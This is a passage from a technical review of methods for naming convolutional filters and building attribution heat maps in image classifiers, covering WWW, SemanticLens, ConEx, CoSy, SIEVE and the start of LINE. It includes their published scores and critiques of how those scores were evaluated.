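WWW's heat map explains the network's decision. It is close to a class activation map, an older kind of heat map, but includes only the most important filters. WWW weights each filter by its contribution but still takes the positions from activation maps, so it doesn't solve the mismatch between the active cell and its cause.

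### How WWW's names and heat maps scored

Like Oikarinen and Weng, Ahn and colleagues tested the names on the outputs of the final layer. They scored the names by F1, which allows for lists of several words, and by hit rate, which counts exact matches with the class name.

| Network | Word list | F1, CLIP-Dissect | F1, WWW | Hit rate, CLIP-Dissect | Hit rate, WWW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | ImageNet class names | 0.729 | 0.772 | 0.933 | 0.955 |
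| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Broden concepts | 0.033 | 0.065 | 0.108 | 0.091 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 80,000 WordNet nouns | 0.365 | 0.420 | 0.456 | 0.645 |
| ResNet-18, places | Places365 class names | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.723 | 0.660 |
| ResNet-18, places | Broden concepts | 0.110 | 0.224 | 0.329 | 0.255 |
| ResNet-18, places | 80,000 WordNet nouns | 0.104 | 0.111 | 0.104 | 0.142 |

WWW did best with the WordNet nouns on ImageNet, which is the most realistic case because a user rarely knows the right names in advance. CLIP-Dissect was clearly better on the network for places when it could choose from the class names. It also had the higher hit rate with Broden on both networks.

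Some of the differences in F1 may come from list length. If a method returns five words and one is right, its precision is 1/5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 1/3. On the network for places with Broden, CLIP-Dissect's F1 is almost exactly a third of its hit rate, as it would be if it had returned five words for each output. WWW's F1 there is nearly as high as its hit rate, so it must have returned much shorter lists. Comparing only the first word from each method would separate the effect of better names from that of shorter lists.

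Network Dissection, MILAN and FALCON almost never gave the exact class name for the ImageNet outputs, with hit rates of 0.001. Network Dissection was limited to Broden's vocabulary, and MILAN writes its own phrases. Ahn and colleagues had to loosen FALCON's threshold to get names for most outputs, so its score includes many names that the original threshold would have excluded. Like CLIP-Dissect's own tests on the final layer, these results are not evidence about how to choose the region. For convolutional filters, Ahn and colleagues give only examples, which they coloured according to whether they thought the name matched.

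WWW's heat maps did well in a test that doesn't involve names. For each photograph, WWW makes one heat map from the filters that contributed to this prediction and another from those that usually contribute to the predicted class. If the two maps differ, the network may have reached its answer in an unusual way. For one misclassified photograph, the cosine similarity was 0.19 for the predicted class and 0.47 for the correct class.

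On ImageNet's validation photographs, this similarity detected wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.903, compared with 0.808 for the network's own confidence. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random wrong prediction as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing gives 0.5. This is good evidence that the contributions capture something about the network's decisions, but the result doesn't depend on whether the names are correct.

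### SemanticLens: from one filter back to the pixels

The method that Dreyer, Berend and colleagues present in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* does use attribution to decide what a filter's images should show. It relies on concept relevance propagation (CRP), which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues published in 2023. CRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that divides an output among the activations that produced it, then divides each share among the activations in the layer before, and continues down to the pixels. In its simplest form, the share of activation $i$ is

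$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\, w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k\, w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

where $a_i$ is its value, $w_{ij}$ is the weight that connects it to activation $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the relevance that $j$ has already received. If an activation of 10 consists of 8 from a cell over the lamp and 2 from a cell over a pillow, those cells receive relevance of 8 and 2.

Ordinary layer-wise relevance propagation starts from a class score to explain the network's decision. CRP can also start from a single filter, and the heat map then shows which pixels caused that filter's response. For example, if a filter responds to grass near animals, the heat map could highlight the animal even if the filter is active only over the grass.

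SemanticLens turns the heat maps into names as follows:

1. Collect the filter's top-activating images. Thirty were enough for stable results on ImageNet.
2. Trace the filter's response in each image back to the pixels, and crop away the parts with less than 1% of the highest attribution.
3. Convert each crop into a vector with a CLIP-like model, and average the vectors.
4. Compare the average with the vectors of candidate words and choose the closest, or leave the filter unnamed if none is close enough.

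The 1% cut-off is lenient. If the most relevant pixel on a lamp has an attribution of 200, the crop keeps a pillow with an attribution of 2. The cut-off should therefore remove only surroundings that had almost no influence, and much of the bedroom could remain. CRP isn't available for vision transformers, so Dreyer and colleagues enlarge a spatial map for those networks, which reintroduces the mismatch.

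SemanticLens describes two differences from WWW: it crops the images, and it averages the image vectors before comparing them with words. If the image vectors all have length 1, the averaging doesn't change how the words rank for a filter, because the average similarity to a word equals the similarity to the average vector multiplied by that vector's length, which is the same for every word. Any difference in the top name would then come from the cropping or the choice of CLIP model.

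Averaging can also blur a polysemantic filter, such as one that responds to clocks and cauliflower. To detect such filters, Dreyer and colleagues divide the crops into two groups by similarity and measure how much the two groups' vectors differ in direction. This measure and two others, for how clear and how similar concepts are, correlated above 0.74 with people's judgements in studies with more than 218 participants.

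### Searching a network by text

Because filters and words share one space, SemanticLens can also search for the filters closest to a given word. In this search, subtracting each filter's similarity to an empty phrase affects the order, because that similarity differs from filter to filter.

Dreyer and colleagues searched a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for "person" and found one filter for hijabs and another for dark skin. The network used the dark-skin filter to recognise steel drums. Cropping alone explains only the filter's response, so it could not have revealed this. To measure how a filter affects decisions, SemanticLens runs CRP a second time, starting from the class score, and records how much relevance reaches the filter.

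For the class "ox", they listed valid concepts, such as curved horns, and spurious ones. The important filters included some for palm trees, carts and Indian people, all of which appear with oxen in the training photographs. (The paper gives the filters for Indian people and long fur the same layer and number, 179, which is either an error or a sign that the filter has several meanings.) In all 26 other classes they checked, the network also used background or spurious features, such as snow for "shovel" and children for "screwdriver".

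They then generated pictures that contained only the spurious features. When a picture contained just one feature, such as a palm tree, the score for "ox" separated the generated pictures from real photographs of oxen almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98. With all three features, the AUROC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's five most likely classes in over half of the pictures. This effect on the output supports the claim that the network uses these features. It is weaker evidence for the names of particular filters, since palm trees could raise the score through other filters.

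In a second audit, Dreyer and colleagues examined a VGG-16 that separates melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin conditions. They used a CLIP model trained on skin lesions and found filters for red skin, blue plasters and the scale bars of rulers. Red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma".

When they deleted 40 of the layer's 512 filters because of such labels, accuracy on photographs without these artefacts rose slightly. But the network was still highly sensitive to the artefacts, and adding a red tint to photographs of other conditions lowered its accuracy by more than 20%. Only retraining with artificial artefacts reduced the problem substantially. The labels may have missed some of the relevant filters, or the network may represent redness partly through filters that mainly detect something else, as Fong and Vedaldi's results would suggest.

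Both audits used cropped images throughout, so we can't tell from their success how much the cropping contributes. One reason to expect a benefit is that, as Dreyer and colleagues point out, a filter for eyes and a filter for noses respond to nearly the same photographs of faces. Whole photographs would give both filters similar vectors. Crops could separate them if the attribution for each filter stays on its own part of the face and the lenient 1% cut-off doesn't bring back the rest of the face.

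## ConEx: concept maps against attribution methods and learned masks

SemanticLens uses attribution maps to help name what a filter detects. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from named concepts, such as "yellow beak", makes a map for each one, and combines these into a single attribution map for the network's decision. This map can be compared with those from ordinary attribution methods, which highlight regions without labelling them.

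### One weight per filter

Several of those methods descend from the class activation map, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). It suits networks that, like ResNets, compute every class score as a weighted sum of the filters' average activations. The map for class $c$ applies the same weights before the averaging:

$$M_c(p) = \sum_k w_k^c\, f_k(p)$$

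Here $f_k(p)$ is filter $k$'s activation at position $p$, and $w_k^c$ is the filter's weight for the class. The values in the map add up to the class score, apart from a constant factor, so each cell shows its contribution to that score.

The weights also rank the filters for a class. Zhou and colleagues looked at the images that most strongly activated the highest-ranked filters and recognised dog faces and body fur for "Lakeland terrier", and sofas, tables and fireplaces for "living room".

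Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks with further layers after the last activation maps. For each filter, it calculates how sensitive the class score is to the activation in each cell, and uses the average sensitivity as the filter's weight. Suppose a filter for fur outputs 5 on each of two dogs, one at the top of the photograph and one at the bottom, but the later layers ignore the bottom. The sensitivities are 2 and 0, so the weight is 1 and Grad-CAM gives both dogs a value of 5. Multiplying each activation by its own cell's sensitivity would give 10 and 0 instead.

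Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, show that this happens in a trained network. They built a variant of VGG16 and cut the connections from the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in its last activation maps. The lowest 24% of the image therefore has no effect on the output, though pixels just above that region can still influence the upper rows, whose receptive fields include them. The network still had the right class among its top five answers for 87.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 90.4% without the cut.

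They then made 200 test images, each with one animal in the usable part and another of the same kind mostly in the unusable band. Seven of the eight methods highlighted the band. They scored each map by comparing the Euclidean norm of its values in the band with that of the whole map. An evenly bright map would score about 49. On the first hundred images, Grad-CAM scored 22.7, Score-CAM 19.9 and Eigen-CAM 51.7.

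HiResCAM, which multiplies cell by cell, scored zero, but its maps were blank over 61% of the image, so they also left out pixels that do influence the output.

This fault can't occur in the last stage of a ResNet, because averaging makes the score equally sensitive to a filter's activation in every cell. WWW's heat maps from that stage therefore don't have it. The fault can occur in earlier layers and in networks that end like VGG16.

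The finding limits what an activation map can show about a single filter, but the map can still be used to name the filter. The fur filter's response to the lower dog supports the name "fur" as well as its response to the upper dog does. But that response doesn't show that the network used the lower dog's fur to classify the photograph.

### Random masks and learned masks

Another way to find out which pixels matter is to hide some of them and see what the network does. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, do this with thousands of random masks. Each one begins as a 7 by 7 grid of random zeros and ones, which they enlarge smoothly and shift by a random distance. A pixel's importance is the average class probability when that pixel is visible:

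$$S(p) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\, N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(p)$$

Here $M_i$ is a mask, $x \odot M_i$ is the photograph with the masked pixels darkened, $f$ is the class probability, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average mask value. The number of masks, $N$, was 8,000 for a ResNet-50. The maps can be noisy because a background pixel can score well if it happens to be visible when the important pixels are. The darkened areas can also cause missingness bias.

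A learned mask comes from a search instead of an average. An earlier version by Fong and Vedaldi balanced three goals: a high class score, a small visible area and a smooth outline. The result depended on how much weight each goal had. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fix the area and allow only smooth masks, which leaves one thing to maximise:

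$$m_a = \arg\max_{\text{area}(m) = a} \Phi(m \otimes x)$$

$\Phi$ is the class score, and $m \otimes x$ is the photograph with everything outside the mask blurred. To enforce the area, the method sorts the mask's values and penalises any difference from a list of zeros and ones with the right number of ones. It repeats the search for several areas and chooses the smallest that keeps the score at least as high as for the whole photograph. If the search has found the best mask for each area, no smaller mask should keep the score that high.

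Without restrictions, the search tends to find odd patterns that fool the network. Even with restrictions, a mask shows only what is sufficient. If a photograph contains two dogs, keeping one may be enough, and the mask may not show that the other would have worked equally well. With the mask's area set to 5% of the image, the search kept the fret board of a banjo and the tusk of an elephant. These regions are useful clues to what the network relies on, but poor outlines of the objects.

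Fong and colleagues also mask filters, using one mask value for each of the 528 filters in a layer of GoogLeNet, an older classifier. They search for the smallest set of filters that preserves the class score. For one photograph, 25 filters were enough. Averaging these masks over all the photographs of a class identifies the filter that matters most for that class. They illustrate such filters with synthetic images but don't name them.

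The output $\Phi$ could also be an intermediate activation, so one could search for the smallest region that keeps a lamp filter active. Unlike the active region, this region would come from testing how the pixels affect the filter. It would be a natural input for a naming method, but the experiments cover only class scores.

### Deletion, insertion and segmentation

To compare maps without asking people, Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two tests. The deletion test removes pixels in order of importance, from highest to lowest, and records the class probability. If the map is right, the probability falls quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. Suppose two maps of the same photograph give these probabilities:

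| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.51 |

Joining map A's points with straight lines gives an area of 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.40 + 0.10) ≈ 0.24. Map A is better because it gives high ranks to the pixels the network needs.

The insertion test starts from a blurred photograph and restores the most important pixels first, so a large area under the classifier's probability curve is good. Petsiuk and colleagues chose blur because pixels on a plain background can create misleading shapes, such as an oval patch that might look like a balloon. For deletion they use a constant colour, since a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings.

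A segmentation test compares the map with a human-drawn outline of the object. The usual measures are the IoU and the share of pixels that the map correctly assigns to object or background. The test checks whether the map covers the object, but the network may have relied on something else. If a network recognises a car partly by the road, a correct map includes the road and scores lower as a result.

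### How ConEx finds its concepts

ConEx builds its list of concepts in three steps:

1. The language model GPT-4o lists visual attributes for each class. For the golden retriever, it suggested "floppy ears" and "black nose", but also "friendly expression".
2. GroundedSAM, a model that outlines whatever a phrase describes, searches for each attribute in photographs of the class.
3. ConEx keeps concepts that GroundedSAM finds in at least 15% of those photographs and that cover enough of the object, with an average IoU of at least 20%.

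For ImageNet, this left 3,602 concepts, though an appendix gives 4,602 for what seem to be the same settings. Nobody has to outline parts such as beaks by hand, but both models learned from data that people supplied.

The third step favours parts of the object over its surroundings. SemanticLens found a ResNet-50 that used snow to recognise shovels. GPT-4o might not list snow as an attribute of a shovel, and if it did, the overlap condition would tend to remove it. A faithful explanation of a network that relies on snow should include snow, although Elisha and colleagues consider it an advantage that their maps exclude spurious correlations.

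ConEx next needs activations that represent only the outlined part, so it faces the masking problem again. For convolutional networks, it uses Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking, but fills in the border around the kept region only at the first layer. This gives the network a little context at the edge while keeping the outlines of small parts, such as beaks and eyes, sharp.

Vision transformers need a different approach, because their patches exchange information throughout the network and removing some can make the rest unstable. ConEx runs the whole photograph through the transformer, takes the patch vectors from layer 6 of 12, and averages those that overlap the outline. As with activation masking, the average still contains information about the surroundings.

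### From a direction to a map

For each concept, ConEx averages the activations from 100 outlined examples and from 100 examples of other concepts. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a direction in the space of activations. In a convolutional network, ConEx then averages over positions, which leaves one weight $d_h$ for each filter $h$. The concept's map is

$$M_k(p) = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_h d_h\, f_h(p)\Big)$$

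before rescaling to between 0 and 1.

Suppose a layer has three filters. On beaks, their average activations are 3, 0.5 and 1, and on other concepts they are 1, 2.5 and 1. The weights are then 2, −2 and 0. A position with activations of 4, 1 and 5 scores 8 − 2 + 0 = 6, so the map highlights it. A position with 1, 3 and 5 scores 2 − 6 + 0 = −4, which becomes zero. The third filter is highly active in both positions, but it doesn't affect either score because its average activation is the same on beaks as on other concepts.

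A ConEx concept map is a class activation map with concept weights instead of class weights, so ConEx names a direction across many filters rather than a single filter. For a ResNet-50, "yellow beak" is a list of 2,048 weights. A filter with a large weight contributes to the concept, as in Net2Vec, but "yellow beak" may still be the wrong name for that filter.

The concept's map shows where the concept appears, whether or not the network uses it to predict the class. ConEx therefore multiplies the map by the class attribution from layer-wise relevance propagation, weighted towards the filters that support the concept. This attribution varies by position, so it should also suppress regions like the unusable band in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network.

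To combine the concepts, ConEx blanks the area where each one is strongest and measures the relative drop in the class probability. The final map is a sum of the concepts weighted by these drops. This procedure is close to running a deletion test on each photograph while building the map, which should help ConEx's score on the actual deletion test.

### How ConEx scored

Elisha and colleagues compared ConEx with eight attribution methods on photographs from ImageNet and two other collections, one of bird species and one of dog breeds. Two of the methods, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, are variants of class activation maps that set each filter's weight by intervention. IIA is an earlier method from the same group. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with areas multiplied by 100. The IoU comes from a separate set of ImageNet photographs with outlines, on which they tested fewer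 methods.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | IoU with object outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 47.03 | 15.48 | not tested |
| Integrated Gradients | 49.12 | 11.54 | not tested |
| FullGrad | 50.72 | 13.67 | not tested |
| RISE | 53.96 | 13.26 | 0.52 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.81 | 12.74 | 0.58 |
| Ablation-CAM | 56.31 | 12.41 | 0.69 |
| Score-CAM | 56.92 | 11.97 | 0.63 |
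| IIA | 58.03 | 9.53 | 0.75 |
| ConEx | 59.11 | 8.49 | 0.76 |

ConEx had the best insertion and deletion scores for all three convolutional networks on all three collections. Its lead over IIA was small, at 0.5 to 1.3 points on insertion and 0.4 to 1.4 on deletion, and there are no error bars. Still, its lead in every comparison suggests a real difference within this experiment.

ConEx's lead over IIA might not hold in another experiment. In Petsiuk and colleagues' test of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, RISE beat Grad-CAM by 5 points on insertion, 72.7 to 67.7. Here RISE lost by almost a point. The two groups used different trained weights and may have prepared the images differently, which was enough to reverse a gap several times as large as ConEx's lead.

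Elisha and colleagues cite the 2019 work on learned masks but did not test it as a baseline, so their results don't show whether ConEx beats a learned mask. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from the pointing game, which checks whether the highest point of a map falls on the right object. In Fong and colleagues' experiments, learned masks did better than RISE in all four combinations of network and dataset, but better than Grad-CAM in only one. The game is also easy to do well at, since always pointing at the centre of the photograph was right 69.6% of the time on one of the datasets.

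ConEx had an insertion score of 58.7 when it used Grad-CAM in place of relevance propagation, compared with 54.9 for Grad-CAM alone. With IIA, the score rose only from 58.4 to 59.0. The concepts therefore improve a weak attribution map considerably but a strong one only slightly. The paper also reports an improvement over relevance propagation alone, but gives no figure for this comparison, which would isolate what the concepts add to the standard version of ConEx.

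A further test used FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds whose parts can be removed without leaving a hole. ConEx scored 0.64 for correctness, and the best other method scored 0.61. Correctness measures whether the parts with high attribution are those whose removal changes the output most. But unlike the attribution methods, ConEx received the list of five removable parts, which it used as its concepts.

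### Two measures of concept quality

Elisha and colleagues also define two measures for the directions. Vector-Concept Match is the average cosine similarity between a concept's direction and the activations from held-out examples of the concept. Concept-Class Match is the average cosine similarity between the direction and the gradient of the class score, which is the direction of change in the activations that raises the score fastest. A direction for "yellow beak" could score high on the first measure and low on the second if the network detects yellow beaks but doesn't use them to predict the class.

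On a ResNet-50, ConEx scored 0.68 on the first measure, and the best of three earlier methods that discover concepts automatically scored 0.56. On the second, ConEx scored 28.0 and the best earlier method scored 23.0; these are presumably cosines multiplied by 100. The first comparison may be biased towards ConEx, because the held-out examples went through ConEx's own masking, which the other methods did not use to build their directions.

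One ablation tests the value of choosing a region more directly. When ConEx built its directions from whole photographs instead of outlined parts, Vector-Concept Match fell from 0.68 to 0.59 and Concept-Class Match from 27.8 to 24.7, averaged over three convolutional networks. Some of the drop in Vector-Concept Match is to be expected, because the held-out examples were also outlined parts. The drop in Concept-Class Match is better evidence that whole photographs mix other things into a direction. No ablation replaces only layer masking with plain blanking, so the benefit of ConEx's more careful masking remains unmeasured.

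### Filters grouped by name

If names capture how a network makes decisions, filters that share a name should form a meaningful part of the decision. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, tested groups of this kind, using names from Network Dissection. Their own method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), ignores names. It divides the space of activations into subspaces, each spanned by a set of directions, and seeks a division in which each subspace contributes strongly to the class in some photographs. The contribution of subspace $k$ is

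$$R_k = (U_k^{\top} a)^{\top} (U_k^{\top} c)$$

where $a$ is the list of filter activations at a position, $c$ describes how the output responds to each of them, and $U_k$ projects both onto the subspace. A direction along which activations vary a lot, but to which the output doesn't respond, contributes nothing.

For "basketball", DRSA produced four maps that Chormai and colleagues recognised as the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. Their test removes the most relevant patches of all four maps at once and fills the gaps from the neighbouring pixels. If the maps highlight different things that matter, the output should fall quickly. These are the areas under the curve for 50 ImageNet classes and two versions of VGG16 with different weights (lower is better):

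| Division of the layer | First version, relevance propagation | Second version, relevance propagation | First version, Shapley values | Second version, Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspaces | 4.07 | 3.47 | 2.96 | 2.78 |
| Filters grouped by Network Dissection | 3.36 | 3.03 | 3.30 | 3.03 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 2.53 | 2.52 | 2.45 |

With relevance propagation, grouping filters by name was clearly better than dividing the layer at random, but with Shapley values it was worse. The Shapley result is less certain because it rests on only ten photographs per class, and the gaps of 0.34 and 0.25 are not much larger than the largest error bars, 0.25 and 0.21. DRSA did best in every case.

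DRSA had the advantage of optimising its subspaces for each class and for relevance to the output. Network Dissection optimises for neither, so the result doesn't show that the filters' names are wrong. Ten filters may all respond to grass, as their name indicates, even if the network uses some to recognise cows and others to recognise golf courses.

In a simpler experiment in the same paper, Chormai and colleagues kept only one filter or one direction in the layer and checked how well the resulting heat map identified the patches that mattered. With the first version of VGG16 and relevance propagation, the most relevant filter scored 7.67, the most relevant direction 5.36, and a random direction 9.28, where lower is better. A single filter can therefore carry much of the evidence for a class, though a well-chosen mixture of filters carries more.

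### A good map with the wrong word

Suppose GroundedSAM outlines eyes whenever ConEx prompts it for a beak. ConEx would build a direction from eyes and label it "beak", and the map would highlight eyes. If the network relies on eyes to recognise the bird, removing them would lower the class probability and give a good deletion score. The segmentation score would also be good, since the eyes lie on the bird. Even Vector-Concept Match would be high, because the held-out examples come from GroundedSAM and also show eyes.

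The human studies might not reveal the mistake either. In one, 58 participants saw a photograph with a highlighted region and had to find the matching concept among five sets of examples. They chose correctly 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with the clustering method ACE and 34% with MCD, another concept-discovery method. Participants also described the concepts in a word or two, but the researchers compared these descriptions only with one another, not with the names in ConEx. If every example of a concept named "beak" showed an eye, people would still agree on "eye" and match the pictures easily. In a separate study, people rated how well the lists of names described each class, and "beak" suits a bird even if it is the wrong name for the concept.

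The deletion test measures whether a region matters to the output, so replacing every word in the finished explanation with a number would not change the result. Testing whether "beak" is the right name would require showing the network beaks without eyes and eyes without beaks, and checking which activate the direction.

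## CoSy, SIEVE and LINE: testing whether a name is right

Researchers can test a proposed name by having an image generator draw the concept, such as a beak or an eye, and checking whether the filter responds to the pictures. Srinivas and colleagues, Bai and colleagues, and Bouanani and colleagues all used this test to score names or choose between them. It needs no annotations or raters, and it works for any phrase that the generator can draw. *CoSy*, which Kopf, Bommer and colleagues published in 2024, turned the test into a benchmark that others can run on the names from any method.

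### Two scores for one set of pictures

To score a name, Kopf and colleagues put it into the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]" and use Stable Diffusion XL to generate 50 pictures. They run the network on these pictures and on a control set of real photographs, usually the validation images of the dataset the network was trained on. They then average the filter's activation map over its positions to get one number per picture.

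Let $A_1$ be the numbers for the generated pictures and $A_0$ those for the control photographs. The first score is an AUC, the same quantity as the AUROC that Ahn and colleagues used to detect wrong predictions:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{|A_0|\,|A_1|} \sum_{a \in A_0} \sum_{b \in A_1} \mathbb{1}[a < b]$$

It is the share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the filter more than the control photograph does, so an unrelated name should score about 0.5. The second score, the mean activation difference (MAD), divides the gap between the two averages by the standard deviation of the control activations:

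$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\mathrm{mean}(A_1) - \mathrm{mean}(A_0)}{\mathrm{sd}(A_0)}$$

Suppose four control photographs give activations of 0, 0, 0 and 2, and three generated pictures give 1, 3 and 5. The generated picture has the higher activation in 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.92. The averages are 0.5 and 3, and the control standard deviation is 1, so the MAD is 2.5. If the strongest generated response were 50 instead of 5, the MAD would rise to 17.5, but the AUC would stay at 0.92 because it depends only on the order of the activations. Once every generated picture has a higher activation than every control photograph, the AUC is at its maximum of 1 and a better name can't raise it.

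### Whether the generated pictures can replace photographs

The scores are of little use if networks respond to generated pictures differently than to photographs. Kopf and colleagues compared generated pictures with photographs for 50 ImageNet classes, using the cosine similarity of their CLIP vectors. The close-up prompt gave the highest average similarity, 0.72, and the painting prompt gave the lowest, 0.64. For places, a plain "photo of" prompt worked better than a close-up.

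They then ran both kinds of picture through four ImageNet classifiers and recorded the output for the correct class. The generated pictures activated it slightly more than the photographs did, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. They also scored two names for each output, the correct class name and a randomly chosen one. Correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, depending on the classifier, and random names scored between 0.44 and 0.49. For the ResNet-18, the MAD was 6.46 for correct names and −0.11 for random ones.

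So the test reliably rejects random names, but naming methods usually make mistakes that are closer to the truth. If a method names a lamp filter "bedroom", the generator will probably draw bedside lamps in most of its bedrooms, because it was trained on photographs in which the two appear together. The wrong name could then score nearly as well as the right one.

A correct name can also score badly if the generator can't produce images of it. Kopf and colleagues say that "white objects", for example, may be too abstract.

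### How *CoSy* ranked the methods

The main comparison covers 50 randomly chosen filters, or their equivalents in vision transformers, from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. The naming methods compared include MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. INVERT, developed by several of the same researchers, picks the concept or logical combination of concepts whose labelled images the filter most consistently ranks above all the others. It therefore needs image labels but no masks. In this comparison, it could use only one concept per name.

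| Network | AUC, MILAN | AUC, CLIP-Dissect | AUC, INVERT | MAD, MILAN | MAD, CLIP-Dissect | MAD, INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 | −0.08 | 4.98 | 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer), ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 1.29 | 1.67 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 (transformer), ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 4.59 | 2.70 |
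| DenseNet-161, places | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 2.52 | 2.21 |
| ResNet-50, places | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 3.73 | 3.54 |

INVERT has the highest AUC, or shares it, on five of the six networks. But it chooses its names by maximising AUC on labelled photographs, which Kopf and colleagues warn may favour it. INVERT and CLIP-Dissect are effectively tied on the four convolutional networks. INVERT's lead in AUC there is at most 0.03, roughly one standard error or less with 50 filters, and CLIP-Dissect has the higher MAD on all four.

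MILAN did little better than chance. Kopf and colleagues think this is largely because it returned names such as "white areas", "nothing" and "similar patterns", which an image generator can hardly depict. "Similar patterns" is useless to a reader anyway, but a filter could respond to white areas, so a low score could be due to either a wrong name or poor generated images.

They also compared the methods layer by layer in a ResNet-18. Scores generally fell in earlier layers, and FALCON, like MILAN, had an AUC of about 0.5. They switched off FALCON's own criteria for accepting filters because fewer than 50 filters in this network met them, too few for a random sample. FALCON's low score therefore includes names for filters that its criteria would normally have excluded.

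### SIEVE: testing names before accepting them

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, make the test part of the naming method itself. Their method, SIEVE, has three stages:

1. **Select.** For each filter in the layer before the final output, divide the 99th percentile of its activations over the probe dataset by the median. Only filters with a ratio above 10 continue, each with its 20 top-activating images.
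2. **Hypothesise.** Crop each image to the area where the filter responds most, and group the crops by similarity. For each group, CLIP picks the two best-matching entries from a list of concepts.
3. **Verify.** Stable Diffusion draws pictures of each candidate name. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the filter more strongly than 99% of the probe images do.

Grouping the crops should help with polysemantic filters because each group gets its own words. In LaViSE's vote, 5 images of cauliflower would compete with 20 of clocks.

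The last stage helps choose between names that both fit a filter's top images. For one filter in a ResNet-18, those images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 0.26 for pictures of the first and 0.98 for pictures of the second. If the top images mostly show dogs with both features, looking at them would not be enough to tell which name is right.

The results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet include two measures. Final-layer similarity is the cosine similarity between the CLIP text vectors of the name given to each output and the correct class name. The activation rate applies to the layer before it, where no correct names exist.

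| Method | Word list | Final-layer similarity | Average activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden | 0.7073 | 45.01% |
| MILAN | writes its own | 0.7192 | 46.10% |
| FALCON | internet captions | 0.7031 | 46.32% |
| WWW | 3,000 common words | 0.7713 | 50.23% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | writes its own | 0.7595 | 51.46% |
| CLIP-Dissect | Broden | 0.7942 | 55.16% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3,000 common words | 0.7868 | 57.91% |
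| SIEVE | 3,000 common words | 0.7914 | 86.29% |

SIEVE's activation rate is about one and a half times CLIP-Dissect's, but their final-layer similarities are almost equal. When both use the same word list, SIEVE's similarity is 0.005 higher, and CLIP-Dissect with Broden's concepts scores higher than either. It would be odd for a method to name filters much better in one layer and no better in the next.

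### Names filtered by the score they report

Part of the gap comes from how Ji and colleagues calculate the activation rate. They average it over all the candidate names, discard every name below that average, and report the average of the rest. Suppose four names have rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. Their average is 0.55, and discarding the last two raises the reported figure to 0.85 without making any of the names better.

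Without the verification stage, SIEVE's rate was 72.87%, so 13.4 points of its 28.4-point lead over CLIP-Dissect depend on filtering names by the same measure used to report the results. The other 15 points are more interesting, but SIEVE's first stage also leaves out filters without a clear preference, which are presumably the hardest to name. Ji and colleagues do not state whether they limited CLIP-Dissect to the selected filters or dropped its low-scoring names too. If they did not apply both steps to CLIP-Dissect, doing so might have closed much of the gap.

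Discarding doubtful names is still sensible, since a missing name does less harm than a wrong one. Some evidence that doesn't involve generated pictures also supports it. Verification raised SIEVE's final-layer similarity from 0.7656 to 0.7914, though this average might also leave out the outputs whose names failed.

Ji and colleagues don't report how many filters still have a name after the check, which a user would need to know. A fairer comparison would put every method's names through the same check, then measure the names that pass on new pictures. Otherwise, if a name passed because the generator happened to draw helpful examples, those same examples would inflate its score.

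SIEVE's activation rate fell to 75.45% and CLIP-Dissect's to 43.16% on a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images. Ji and colleagues attribute the drop to the generator, whose pictures differ from real aerial photographs in perspective and texture. In a specialised field, a low activation rate may therefore reflect the generator's shortcomings more than a wrong name.

### LINE: using the test to search

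SIEVE tests names that CLIP has already proposed. *LINE*, by Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, goes a step further and lets the test results guide the search for new ones. It begins with ImageNet's 1,000 class names and records how strongly the filter responds to 50 photographs of each class. The five best names go onto a scoreboard, with five random ones for variety, and LINE rescores all ten on generated pictures. It then repeats the following steps ten times:

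1. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the names and scores and proposes a new concept of one to three words.
2. Stable Diffusion XL draws five pictures of the concept, with varying camera angles and lighting.
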